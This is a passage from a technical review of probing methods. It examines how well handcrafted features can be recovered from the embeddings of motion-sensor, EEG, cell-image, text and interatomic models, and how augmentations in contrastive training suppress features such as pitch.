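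As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose TCNet, a network that computes the handcrafted features in an explicit internal layer, then rescales and shifts each family of features to suit the input. It had the best macro-F1 on four of the five datasets. Without the adjustments, its macro-F1 on UCI-HAR fell from 97.7% to 89.3%, below the 92.6% that the random forest reached with the same features, so the features alone don't explain TCNet's success. Its success also doesn't show that other networks lack the features, since a network could benefit from receiving in a simple form something it already encodes in a complicated one.

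### Scores far below zero

Yao and colleagues ran a second probe on a network that other researchers had pretrained on wrist recordings from about 100,000 people in the UK Biobank health study. The network had learned without activity labels, by detecting whether recordings were reversed, shuffled or stretched in time. Yao and colleagues tested it on UCI-HAR and on PAMAP2, whose participants wore sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. The table compares the pretrained network's R² with that of an untrained copy.

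| Feature family | UCI-HAR, untrained | UCI-HAR, pretrained | PAMAP2, untrained | PAMAP2, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | −1.78 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −1.71 |
| Statistics | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.29 | −1.53 |
| Temporal crossing | 0.49 | 0.30 | −1.36 | −1.89 |
| Filterbank | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.97 | −2.02 |
| Quantiles | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.10 | −1.96 |
| Autocorrelation | −0.05 | −0.96 | 0.48 | −0.83 |

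The pretrained network's average was −0.08 on UCI-HAR and −1.66 on PAMAP2. Yao and colleagues infer that pretraining moved the embeddings away from these features, and that the problem is worse the more the new data differ from single-wrist-sensor recordings.

Missing information alone, however, would give a score near 0, because a well-fitted probe can always predict the mean. At −1.66, the probe's mean squared error is 2.66 times the variance of the feature. Its predictions must have varied a lot or been far from the true values, which can happen when the probe overfits or when the people in the test set differ from those in the fitting set.

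Overfitting can easily produce scores this low. For an embedding unrelated to the feature, ordinary regression with $p$ weights and $n$ fitting examples has an expected score of about

$$R^2 \approx -\frac{p}{n-p-1},$$

under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for fitting error. The score reaches −1.66 when there are about 62 weights for every 100 examples. The pretrained network turns each three-axis sensor signal into 1,024 numbers, and PAMAP2 has twelve such signals. If Yao and colleagues joined the twelve embeddings, as they did for their own encoder, the probe had 12,288 weights and only 12,699 fitting windows. A strong ridge penalty would limit the damage, but they don't report the penalty they used.

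An EEG study shows how much the number of examples affects a probe's score. In *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, Zare (2026) reduced the embeddings of the EEG model CBraMod to at most 50 coordinates and trained a ridge probe on them to predict the persistence of slow fluctuations in the strength of a person's alpha rhythm. With the same encoder and feature, R² was 0.12 on 764 recordings and −0.23 on a subset of 199. Starting from 0.12, the formula for fitting error predicts about −0.18 for the smaller set, close to the observed score.

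Differences between people can have as large an effect. PAMAP2's test set contains data from only one person. Suppose a probe would explain 90% of a feature's variance for this person, but an unusual sensor angle shifts all its predictions up by 1.6 standard deviations. The mean squared error is then 0.1 + 1.6² = 2.66 times the variance, so R² is −1.66 even though the encoder represents the feature well.

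The untrained network scored −1.78 for spectral features on UCI-HAR and −1.36 for temporal crossing on PAMAP2, which is further evidence that the lowest scores don't measure what pretraining removed. It scored 0.97 for filterbank features on both datasets. Yao and colleagues report its average on UCI-HAR as 0.10, but its six scores average −0.06, almost the same as the pretrained network's −0.08.

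On PAMAP2 the untrained network did better for every feature family, so pretraining made the features harder for this probe to recover. A random forest using the pretrained embeddings still recognised the same test person's activities with a macro-F1 of 88.0%, compared with 89.4% for a forest using the handcrafted features. Cross-validation among the people in the fitting set would show how much of the failure comes from the change of person. The squared correlation for the test person would show whether the predictions were only shifted or rescaled.

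A comparison between two negative scores is also hard to interpret. Zare tested whether shuffling a recording's segments made the alpha measure harder to predict. For the EEG model LaBraM, the score was −0.18 in the original order and −0.14 after shuffling. Zare treats this result as uninformative because a probe that does worse than guessing the mean can't show whether order matters.

### Sixty-three clinical features in EEG models

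*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) is a much larger audit. It covers three pretrained models (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM) and five tasks: detecting depression, detecting mental stress, detecting seizures, staging sleep, and classifying seizure-related patterns in the TUSL dataset. It tests 63 features in six families, which cover the shape of the waveform, power in frequency bands, changes in power over time, signal complexity, coupling between frequencies, and relations between electrodes. Each feature was tested in each model on each task, for a total of 945 combinations.

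For every combination, the researchers averaged each of the model's twelve layers into a vector of 200 numbers and fitted a ridge probe to each vector. They used validation data to choose the penalty and the best layer, and they set negative R² values to zero. A feature counted as encoded if its validation R² was at least 0.04 and at least 0.01 above the scores for shuffled and random targets. The best layer's score also had to be at least 0.002 higher than the second-best layer's, and for features with several columns, no single column could account for more than 90% of the total score.

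By this standard, the models encoded 847 of the 945 combinations, or 89.6%. Frequency features scored highest, with median R² values between about 0.7 and 0.85, while features measuring coupling between frequencies or relations between electrodes had moderate scores. The 89.6% figure is hard to interpret, because a feature can pass with 96% of its variance unexplained. The audit would also class a well-encoded feature as not encoded if its R² differed too little between layers, such as 0.800 in one and 0.799 in the next.

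The audit also has no untrained control, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed. Jeon and colleagues made that comparison for task labels and found that three of six EEG models did no better than untrained copies at sleep staging, although pretrained CBraMod beat its copy by 0.135. The models' designs may also make frequency features easy to recover. According to *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), CBraMod and CSBrain add information from the magnitude spectrum to their embeddings, and LaBraM's training targets are defined by a component that learns from the amplitude and phase of each frequency.

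It is also unclear whether the scores reflect what the models learned in pretraining or in later training for each task. The audit's main text refers to released checkpoints fine-tuned on the tasks, but according to its appendix, only the final classifier was trained. If the whole model was fine-tuned, it may have learned some features from the task labels.

### Erasing a feature

To test whether a model uses a feature, the researchers removed it from the best layer and measured how much the model's task score fell. Let $h$ be the embedding at that layer, with mean $\mu_h$, and let $z$ hold the feature's values, with mean $\mu_z$. The researchers computed the covariance between them and split it into orthogonal directions by singular value decomposition:

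$$\Sigma_{hz} = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu_h)(z-\mu_z)^\top] = U S V^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ with non-negligible singular values, collected in $U_r$, are the embedding directions that vary with the feature. The researchers replaced each embedding by

$$h' = h - U_r U_r^\top (h - \mu_h)$$

and ran the rest of the network as usual. The new embedding has essentially no covariance with the feature, so a linear probe can do little better than guess the mean.

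In the toy encoder, the direction that predicts the zero-crossing rate had no effect on the decision, so that feature would count as encoded but unused in the audit.

The researchers classed an encoded feature as used if removing it reliably lowered the task score on test data, the drop survived a correction for testing 63 features, and the drop was larger than that from removing random directions. This held for 648 combinations, or 68.6%. Another 199 were encoded but unused. All three models used 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks.

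These figures probably overstate how many separate features the models use, because many of the features are correlated. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and a model uses only the second. Erasing the first also removes 81% of the variance of the second, so the task score falls and both features count as used. The researchers grouped features with correlations of at least 0.8 when they added up each family's effect, and the totals hardly changed. But they did not use the groups to revise which individual features counted as used, and for LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features were counted.

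The eraser can also damage unrelated information. It is a simplified version of LEACE, a method that removes a feature's linear trace while changing the embedding as little as possible. Suppose an embedding has coordinates $h_1 = z$ and $h_2 = 0.6z + 0.8e$, where $z$ is the feature and $e$ is something unrelated with the same variance. LEACE would return $(0,\ 0.8e)$. The simplified eraser returns about $(-0.35e,\ 0.59e)$, which weakens $e$ in the second coordinate and adds it to the first, where the next layer wasn't trained to handle it. The task score could then fall partly because $e$ was disturbed.

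Removing random directions is a weak control for such damage. Covariance with a feature tends to be largest along directions in which the embedding varies a lot, whereas a random direction contains on average only 0.5% of the variance of a 200-number embedding. Erasing a shuffled version of the feature would be a fairer control, because chance covariances also tend to be larger along high-variance directions. The researchers recorded the results of this control but did not use them to decide which features counted as used.

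LaBraM's results on TUSL suggest that erasing features did cause general damage. Erasing any one of six features, including a measure of slow-wave variance and the relative power of fast rhythms, lowered the model's macro-F1 from 0.700 to about 0.171, roughly what it would score by giving every recording the same one of three labels. It is more likely that each edit broke the model than that the model depended completely on each of six different features.

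Researchers can change the input instead of editing embeddings. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG deep learning* (2026) reports that flattening the spectrum of the recordings lowered LaBraM's score for detecting abnormal EEG by 0.075. This approach also needs controls, because another model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500, the level of guessing, even after a sham edit.

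### How much of the models' advantage the features recover

The audit's last test measured how well the used features could replace the model. For each model and task, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the features that the model used. They trained a second one on the same number of columns of random noise. The closure ratio compares their scores with the model's:

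$$\text{closure} = \frac{M_{\text{features}} - M_{\text{noise}}}{M_{\text{model}} - M_{\text{noise}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the features do as well as the model, and 0 means they do no better than noise. The ratio averaged 0.793 over the 15 model-task pairs. It was close to 1 for depression (0.97 to 1.01) and lowest on average for stress (0.45 to 0.68).

A much simpler set of features, the power in five frequency bands, does at least as well. Putting the researchers' scores for a classifier that used only these features into the same formula gives an average closure of about 0.82. For TUSL and seizure detection, band power alone beat the used features with all three models. The larger feature sets may have overfitted, at least on TUSL, which has only 109 training recordings.

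The high ratios therefore show mainly that simple features predict these labels well. They aren't evidence that the models rely on the same features, because the logistic regression doesn't use the models' embeddings.

### A feature that barely varied

Probes predicted one feature, the Higuchi fractal dimension, poorly in nearly every model and task. This feature measures how jagged a signal is. In a quality check, the researchers found that it had almost no variance in four of the five datasets, which left almost nothing for a probe to predict. The poor results therefore don't show that all three models fail to represent it.

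The formula explains why. The researchers used a quick approximation, which starts with the average change in the signal over a lag of $k$ samples,

$$L(k) = \text{mean}_t\, |x_{t+k} - x_t|, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 8 .$$

The feature approximates fractal dimension as the slope of $\log L(k)$ against $\log(1/k)$, clipped to the range 0 to 3. Most recordings change more over longer lags, so $L(k)$ rises with $k$, the slope is negative, and the feature is 0 whatever the fractal dimension. For a random walk, for example, $L(k)$ grows as $\sqrt{k}$ and the slope is −0.5 before clipping. The standard Higuchi method also divides $L(k)$ by $k^2$, which would give 1.5 for the same signal.

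Checking each target's variance before fitting would catch a nearly constant feature like this one. Researchers should also check the variance in the test set, since a feature can vary widely across the fitting data but hardly at all in one test person. A very small test variance makes R² strongly negative even when the errors are small, and one such feature can pull down a whole family's average. If nine features have an R² of 0.4 and a tenth has −20.2, their mean is −1.66.

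Features with similar names can also measure different things. According to the EEG audit, CBraMod and LaBraM encode an exponent from detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how persistent a signal's fluctuations are. Zare used the same method but couldn't recover the exponent from any of five models reliably across two groups of patients. Both results can be correct because, as Zare points out, the audit analysed the raw signal over windows of 0.08 to 2.56 seconds, whereas Zare analysed the strength of the alpha rhythm over 2 to 23.8 seconds.

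### High scores for band power, weak encoding of rhythms

The audit's high frequency scores seem to conflict with the findings of *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models*, which tested reconstruction-based models on artificial EEG. An EEG spectrum combines a smooth background, in which power falls as frequency rises, with peaks produced by brain rhythms. The models' embeddings captured the background well but under-represented the rhythms, especially at higher frequencies.

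The two findings are compatible because band power includes both the background and the rhythm. Suppose the background contributes a variance of 4 to the logarithm of alpha-band power and the alpha rhythm independently contributes 1. An encoder that represents the background perfectly and the rhythm not at all would score 4/5 = 0.8, well within the range that the audit found. None of the audit's 16 frequency features separates the rhythm from the background, so an encoder could score high without representing the rhythm.

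Such a gap is plausible because many of these models learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording, and a squared-error loss rewards them most for getting the largest components right. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the background carries most of the low-frequency variance, and that its slope and level differ from person to person. Differences between people may therefore also affect a probe that relies on the background.

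A linear probe failed to recover even the background from one model, LaBraM. When Zare predicted the background's slope in two groups of patients, R² was −0.01 and −0.04 for LaBraM, compared with 0.46 and 0.65 for CBraMod. Both models had high scores for frequency features in the audit, but the two studies used different targets and data. Zare also had only one example per person, 199 in one group and 79 in the other, so the LaBraM result is weak evidence of a gap.

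Jeon and colleagues accidentally built a model with a much clearer gap. They designed its input filters for frequencies between 2 and 100 Hz, but a programming error made the filters pass mainly frequencies below 1 Hz. The share of the signal's power between 8 and 30 Hz fell from 14% to 0.58%. With its weights frozen, the model ranked last of six at detecting Alzheimer's disease, staging sleep and recognising emotions, three tasks that people usually solve with band power. It ranked first on tasks involving imagined movement and brief responses to events, where slow signals can help. As with the audio encoders that normalise loudness, both the model's design and its scores are evidence of the gap.

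### Why the two audits look so different

The audits differ in almost every choice that affects a reconstruction score.

| Choice | Motion sensors | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's training | Activity labels, or detecting altered recordings | Mostly filling in hidden parts of recordings |
| Layer | One | Best of twelve, chosen on validation data |
| Ridge penalty | Not reported | Best of four, chosen on validation data |
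| Negative scores | Kept | Set to zero |
| Standard for "encoded" | None stated; 0.22 and 0.27 count as weak | R² of at least 0.04, plus further conditions |
| Untrained control | Yes | No |

The standard for "encoded" affects the headline results most. If Yao and colleagues had used the EEG audit's threshold of 0.04, five of TimesNet's six family averages (83%) would have passed, close to the EEG audit's 89.6%. Only autocorrelation would have failed. Setting negative scores to zero would also have changed the average of −1.66 to 0.

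Some of the difference probably comes from the encoders. To fill in a missing stretch of EEG, a model must represent the signal's strength at each frequency. A network that only labels activities can discard much of that information, and one that detects reversed or shuffled recordings mainly needs their order in time. Researchers could measure the effect of these tasks by training one architecture for each task on the same recordings, then fitting the same tuned probe to every version and to an untrained copy.

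## Comparisons across encoders: cell images, text and atoms

Studies that run the same probe on several encoders avoid many of the differences between the motion and EEG audits. Three such studies compared encoders of cell images, text and atomic structures, and in all three the ranking of the encoders depended on the test.

### Cell images with and without their background

In Cell Painting, biologists stain six parts of the cell with fluorescent dyes to see how a drug or a genetic change alters it. They traditionally describe the resulting images with CellProfiler, software that measures each cell's size, shape, brightness and texture. In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) tested how well embeddings from three encoders predict such measurements. The encoders were DINOv3, trained on natural images; OpenPhenom, trained on microscope images of treated cells;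 and SubCell, trained on images of proteins inside cells.

They prepared four versions of every cell image. The first was the full crop around the cell, and the second was the same crop with everything outside the cell blacked out. The other two were copies of these with a small square in each corner, whose brightness encoded the number of cells in the surrounding field. They then fine-tuned each encoder separately on each version to match images with the treatment the cells had received.

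The probe's input was the average embedding of all the cells in a well (a small chamber on a laboratory plate), compressed to 50 numbers. Ridge regression predicted 1,358 to 1,443 cell measurements from those numbers, depending on the dataset. The score was the median correlation between predicted and true values in a batch of experiments not used to fit the probe. A separate test, replicate matching, measured how reliably wells with the same treatment on different plates had similar embeddings, with 1 as a perfect score.

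| Dataset | Encoder | Matching, full crop | Matching, cell only | Features, full crop | Features, cell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx3-core | SubCell | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| RxRx3-core | DINOv3 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| RxRx3-core | OpenPhenom | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| JUMP-CP | SubCell | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| JUMP-CP | DINOv3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| JUMP-CP | OpenPhenom | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
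| RxRx1 | SubCell | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| RxRx1 | DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| RxRx1 | OpenPhenom | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

On RxRx3-core, removing the background improved feature prediction and worsened matching for all three encoders. On JUMP-CP, it also improved feature prediction but barely changed matching. The full crop already contains the cell, so blacking out the rest adds almost no information about it. The fine-tuned encoders must have kept more information about the cell, or put it in a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

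The fine-tuning task probably explains part of the improvement. It rewards any clue to the treatment, including neighbouring cells, crowding and the effects of a well's position on its plate. Without a background, an encoder can use only the cell, so more of the 50 numbers are likely to describe it. The black surroundings also mark the exact outline within which the software measures, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the first.

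An embedding can score well on replicate matching by using information from anywhere in the image, so removing the background lowers the score. The drop was small on JUMP-CP, where ten laboratories randomised the plate layouts, so the background contained little information about the treatment.

One test by Treis and colleagues suggests that background clues carry over between batches of experiments, although they conclude otherwise. They took wells from a held-out batch and checked whether the ten most similar wells from other batches included the same treatment. For SubCell on RxRx3-core, the score was 0.31 with full crops and 0.10 with cells alone. If the background were useful only within a batch, full crops should have lost their advantage in this test, but the advantage grew.

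Context outside the cell can raise a feature score. On RxRx1, adding the corner squares to the cell-only images raised DINOv3's score from 0.41 to 0.52, although the squares contain no part of the cell. Crowded cells often differ in size and shape from uncrowded ones, so the probe may have used crowding to predict measurements the encoder represented poorly. Treis and colleagues fine-tuned each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

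### Why shape scored lowest

The feature families ranked in the same order for every encoder, image version and dataset. Median correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 for intensity and texture, and from 0.02 to 0.34 for shape. Because R² can't exceed the squared correlation, the median R² was at most about 0.46 for intensity and texture and 0.12 for shape, so more than half of a typical feature's variance was unexplained even in the best-recovered families.

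Treis and colleagues leave three explanations open:

- Vision transformers, the architecture of all three encoders, may represent shape poorly.
- Pretraining on fluorescence images may favour brightness and texture.
- The fine-tuning task may give encoders little reason to keep shape, if shape rarely distinguishes one treatment from another.

They add that a ridge probe can't show whether shape is missing or encoded nonlinearly. The second explanation can't account for the whole pattern, because DINOv3 was pretrained on natural images and showed the same order. The other two apply equally to all three encoders. Probing the encoders before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

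Data filtering may also have lowered the shape scores. Treis and colleagues discarded cells in the top and bottom 2.5% for nuclear area, cytoplasmic area and the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio. This directly narrows the range of sizes, which tends to lower correlations, but affects brightness only indirectly.

The compression to 50 numbers could have had a similar effect. Treis and colleagues first rescaled the embeddings so that untreated wells varied equally in every direction. They then kept the directions of greatest variance, which are mainly those in which treatments change cells more than untreated wells normally differ from one another. If the treatments in a dataset rarely change cell shape, this step could remove information about shape even when the encoder represented it well. Probing single-cell embeddings before averaging or compression would show whether the encoder represented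 shape.

### Text features and the size of the language model

*Routing Without Embeddings* tested whether larger encoders have fewer gaps, using seven Qwen2.5 language models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper studies routing, which means sending each query to the language model most likely to answer it well. Larger encoders hardly improved the router, whose accuracy stayed between 76.31% and 76.52% across all seven sizes.

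To find out why, they tried to predict 128 text features from each model's embedding of a query, which was the model's vector for the last token. Each feature is a regular expression that matches a character pattern, such as digits, capitalised words or brackets. They fitted a ridge probe and a neural network with two hidden layers, tuning both on validation data. The table gives R² averaged over four collections of queries, with more weight on features that mattered for routing.

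| Parameters (billions) | Ridge probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.820 |
| 1.5 | 0.652 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.842 |
| 7 | 0.713 | 0.841 |
| 14 | 0.734 | 0.852 |
| 32 | 0.727 | 0.833 |
| 72 | 0.751 | 0.848 |

From the smallest model to the largest, R² rises by 0.139 with the ridge probe but by only 0.028 with the neural probe, which scores highest on the 14-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two probes falls from 0.208 to 0.097. Larger models therefore seem mainly to make the features easier to read linearly, while a nonlinear probe can recover most of the same information from the smallest model. This fits the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which implies that even a small model's last vector almost certainly determines the whole prompt.

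The choice of probe also changes the ranking of designs. ModernBERT-base, a smaller text encoder, scored higher than the smallest Qwen model with the ridge probe (0.673 to 0.612) but lower with the neural probe (0.774 to 0.820).

### Wider embeddings and the linear score

Part of the linear gain may come from wider embeddings. The smallest Qwen model produces 896 numbers per query and the largest 8,192, so the ridge probe has about nine times as many inputs with the largest model. Extra coordinates can help even if they add no information. In the earlier example with $y = h^2$, adding $h^2$ to the embedding as a second coordinate would raise the linear probe's score from 0 to 1.

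The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models both produce embeddings of 5,120 numbers, and the larger one scored slightly lower with the ridge probe, so more than doubling the parameters gave no linear gain here. But width isn't the only influence, because ModernBERT-base and E5-base both produce 768 numbers and scored 0.673 and 0.561.

Width also increases fitting error. R2Bench had the fewest fitting queries, 18,580. With that many, ordinary regression would multiply the best attainable error by about 1.79 for the 72-billion model and by 1.05 for the smallest. Ridge regression reduces this extra error but may not eliminate it. R2Bench was also the only collection on which the 72-billion model did not score higher than the 14-billion one (0.667 versus 0.670).

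Researchers could isolate the effect of width by passing the smallest model's embeddings through a random nonlinear layer with 8,192 outputs, then refitting the ridge probe. The random layer can't add information about the query, so any improvement would come from the new format.

### A feature list that favours recoverable features

The 128 features were derived from another language model, Gemma-2-2B, so they were not a neutral sample of text properties. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many units that are each active only occasionally, and grouped its 16,384 units into 128 families. A language model then wrote candidate regular expressions for each family, and the researchers kept the one whose values best tracked how often the family's units were active.

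A property that Gemma's internal units did not track was therefore unlikely to enter the list. Other language models probably represent many of the same properties, so their high scores on this list are weak evidence that they have few gaps.

The study includes a second list of features that could be used to test for this bias. As a comparison for routing, the researchers had a language model write these 128 features without seeing any of Gemma's units. Their values followed the activity of Gemma's units less closely than those of the main list did, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.47. If the Qwen models also scored lower on the second list, selection would explain part of their success on the first.

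Of the 128 features, 124 are raw counts, and most counts rise with the length of the query, so a probe that recovered only the length could score well on many of them. The feature list also contains duplicates, including five identical counts of capitalised words and three identical counts of digits, so an average over features gives these properties extra weight.

TF-IDF, a much simpler representation that uses weighted counts of words and short character sequences, outperformed all the neural encoders. It scored 0.877 with a ridge probe, higher than any Qwen model reached with either probe. The features are directly visible in the text, and language models appear to make them harder to recover than TF-IDF does.

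The appendix of *Routing Without Embeddings* gives means and medians but no scores for individual features, so readers can't tell which features the encoders represent worst. The averages still show that some features scored much lower than others. For the 72-billion model with the neural probe, the unweighted mean was 0.761 and the median 0.852. The better half of the features therefore averages at least 0.852, which means the worse half averages at most 0.67.

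TF-IDF had a similar pattern, with a mean of 0.745 and a median of 0.900. So some features may be hard to predict from any of these representations, perhaps because those features hardly vary. For example, if few queries contain Cyrillic letters, those few would determine that feature's score.

### Predicting one model's embedding from another's

Handcrafted features can reveal only the gaps that someone thought to measure. Another approach is to use one model's whole embedding as the target for another, as Nolasco and colleagues did with animal-sound encoders. Goscinski, Fraux and colleagues (2020), in *The role of feature space in atomistic learning*, defined a standard score for this, the global feature reconstruction error, or GFRE. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the embeddings that models A and B produce for test example $i$, both centred on zero, and let $P$ be the best linear map from A to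 B on a separate fitting set. Then

$$\mathrm{GFRE}(A \to B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert b_i - P a_i \rVert^2}.$$

If B's coordinates are scaled so that their variances add up to 1, the squared error is approximately $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is calculated over the whole embedding. A GFRE of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a GFRE of 1 means the map does no better than predicting the mean.

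The score depends on direction. Suppose A contains one number, $u$, and B contains $u$ and an unrelated number $v$, each accounting for half of B's variance. B reconstructs A perfectly, so GFRE(B → A) is 0. A can reconstruct only half of B's variance, so GFRE(A → B) is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Goscinski and colleagues would call B more descriptive than A. If both errors were high, they would say the two models contain complementary information.

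The same scores can arise when neither model lacks information that the other has. Let A contain $h$, with a standard normal distribution, and let B contain $h$ and a rescaled $h^2$, again with equal variances. The errors are still 0 and 0.71, even though A determines B completely. To detect such cases, Goscinski and colleagues defined a local error, LFRE, computed by fitting a separate linear map around each example using only its nearest neighbours in A. The local error is close to 0 in this second case because a curve is almost straight over a short stretch. In the first case it stays near 0.71 because examples with similar $u$ can have any value of $v$.

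Goscinski and colleagues also tested the method on a case where the answer was known in advance. Some methane molecules have different structures but identical values for all descriptors that involve an atom and two of its neighbours, which therefore cannot distinguish them. When the researchers used these descriptors to reconstruct richer ones that involve three neighbours, the local error was very large for exactly those molecules and low for molecules far from them. The error was essentially zero when they reconstructed the simpler descriptors from the richer ones.

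### Four models of atoms

*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2026) computes both errors for four networks that predict the energy of molecules and materials from the positions of their atoms. Each network describes every atom's surroundings with a vector. The table gives each network's average error in reconstructing the other three networks' vectors.

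| Source model | Vector width | Training structures | Average GFRE | Average LFRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET-MAD | 512 | 96,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| DPA-3.1 | 240 | 163 million | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | 128 | 569 million | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 144 | 1.58 million | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The overall average GFRE was 0.66, or an R² of about 0.56. The models therefore represent atoms quite differently, although their predictions are similarly accurate. Chorna and colleagues explain that the training task only weakly constrains an embedding. A model could in principle store the energy in one coordinate and fill the others with unrelated information.

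MACE-MP-0b3 was the easiest model to reconstruct and DPA-3.1 the hardest, so by this measure MACE-MP-0b3 contains the least that the others lack. It was also the worst at reconstructing the others linearly, but its local error was the second lowest, which suggests that much of what it seemed to lack is present in nonlinear form.

PET-MAD reconstructed the others best despite having by far the smallest training set. The evaluation used structures from the same collection as its training data, so Chorna and colleagues repeated the test on another collection and found similar trends. They did not rule out an effect of vector width, and PET-MAD has the widest vectors. Its lead over MACE-MP-0b3 shrank from 0.10 to 0.02 on the local error.

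The local errors may be too low. Chorna and colleagues drew 1,000 test atoms at random from 258,561 and fitted the maps on all the rest. The structures contain about 27 atoms on average, so most test atoms had others from the same structure in the fitting set. In a crystal, some of those atoms can have the same surroundings as the test atom. Holding out whole structures would remove this overlap.

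Comparisons between closely related models are easier to interpret. PET-MAD and PET-MAD-DOS have nearly the same architecture and the same vector width and training data. PET-MAD learned to predict energies and forces, while PET-MAD-DOS learned to predict the density of states, which describes how many electron states exist at each energy. Reconstructing PET-MAD's embedding from PET-MAD-DOS's gave a GFRE of 0.56, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. Learning the density of states, the more detailed target, seems to have produced a richer embedding. Still, a linear map could not fully reconstruct either embedding from the other.

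The clearest one-way result came from two MACE models tested on organic molecules. Features from the model trained on materials reconstructed those from the model trained only on organic molecules almost perfectly, with a GFRE of 0.02. In the other direction the error was 0.36, or an R² of about 0.87. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the organic model can't fully capture the broader range of structures the materials model has learned. However, the local error was only 0.04, so on these molecules the organic model may contain nearly the same information in a different form.

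Model size had no consistent effect. Small, medium and large versions of one materials model reconstructed one another almost perfectly, but in the organic series, the smaller versions reconstructed the large one with an average GFRE of 0.48.

### What the rankings can support

A ranking can guide the choice of an encoder when the intended use resembles the test. For images like those in RxRx3-core, OpenPhenom with the background removed is the better choice for estimating cell measurements with a linear model. SubCell with full crops is better for matching replicates, which are wells that received the same treatment. The cell measurements scored only 0.01 for replicate matching on that dataset, so an encoder that reproduced them perfectly could still be useless for that task.

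Rankings can also support claims about cause when the encoders differ in only one respect, as with the two PET-MAD models. MACE-MP-0b3 and PET-MAD differ in architecture, width and training data, so we can't tell from their scores which of these matters. Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't make two models interchangeable. Goscinski and colleagues found that changing how strongly a descriptor weights distant atoms affected predictions, even though the descriptor remained almost perfectly reconstructable.

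A comparison of whole embeddings can miss small but important properties. If a property accounts for 1% of the target's variance and the source model lacks it completely, the GFRE can still be as low as $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1. If all the models lack a property, their embeddings could still reconstruct one another perfectly. Finding that gap requires a target from outside the models, such as a handcrafted feature or an input that researchers have altered in a known way.

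## Controlled experiments: why some features are recovered poorly

In an audit, researchers have to infer the cause of a low score. In controlled experiments, they instead change one part of an encoder's training, or give a network a task that forces it to compute a known feature, and then measure how well a probe recovers that feature.

### How contrastive training discourages a feature

Contrastive training teaches an encoder without labels. Researchers make two copies of each recording or image and randomly alter each copy using augmentations, such as pitch shifts or colour changes. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar vectors and to give copies of different inputs dissimilar vectors.

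If one copy has the vector $z_i$ and its partner has $z_p$, the usual loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose the augmentation shifts each copy's pitch up or down at random. Encoder A ignores the shift, so partners have a similarity of 1, and copies of different recordings have a similarity of 0. Encoder B is the same, except that it uses 20% of each vector's squared length to encode whether the shift was up or down. Half of all partner pairs have opposite shifts, and their similarity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Copies of different recordings with the same shift have a similarity of 0.2. With $\tau = 0.1$ and 100 copies of other recordings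 in the batch, the average loss is 0.005 for encoder A and 0.34 for encoder B. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards ignoring the shift.

This also discourages the encoder from representing pitch, because a copy's pitch is the original pitch plus the shift. Without pitch shifting, pitch would help to identify a copy's partner, since both copies would have the same pitch and most other recordings would have a different one, but the shift makes pitch a misleading cue.

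### Switching one augmentation on or off

Guinot, Quinton and Fazekas (2024) tested this on music in *Leave-One-EquiVariant*. They trained the same encoder several times on 2,900 hours of recordings. The basic augmentations, such as noise and reverberation, left pitch and tempo intact. Some versions added pitch shifts of up to four semitones, speed changes of up to 30%, or both. The researchers then used small neural probes to predict musical properties from the frozen embeddings. The table shows accuracy in percent, with partial credit for near misses in key.

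| Augmentations | Key | Pitch of single notes | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 57.4 | 85.4 | 70.4 |
| Basic set and pitch shifts | 16.7 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
| Basic set and speed changes | 64.7 | 89.2 | 36.0 |
| Basic set and both | 15.9 | 80.1 | 65.1 |

Pitch shifts lowered the scores for key and pitch but not tempo, while speed changes did the reverse. A general decline in the encoder's quality can't explain this pattern. The encoder's score for assigning descriptive tags to music rose slightly with each addition, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the losses.

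The model lost only part of its pitch information when trained with pitch shifts. The probe still identified the correct pitch, out of 112 possible pitches, for 74.8% of single notes. One reason may be that each copy had only a 50% chance of being shifted. In about a quarter of pairs neither copy was shifted, so pitch still helped to match them.

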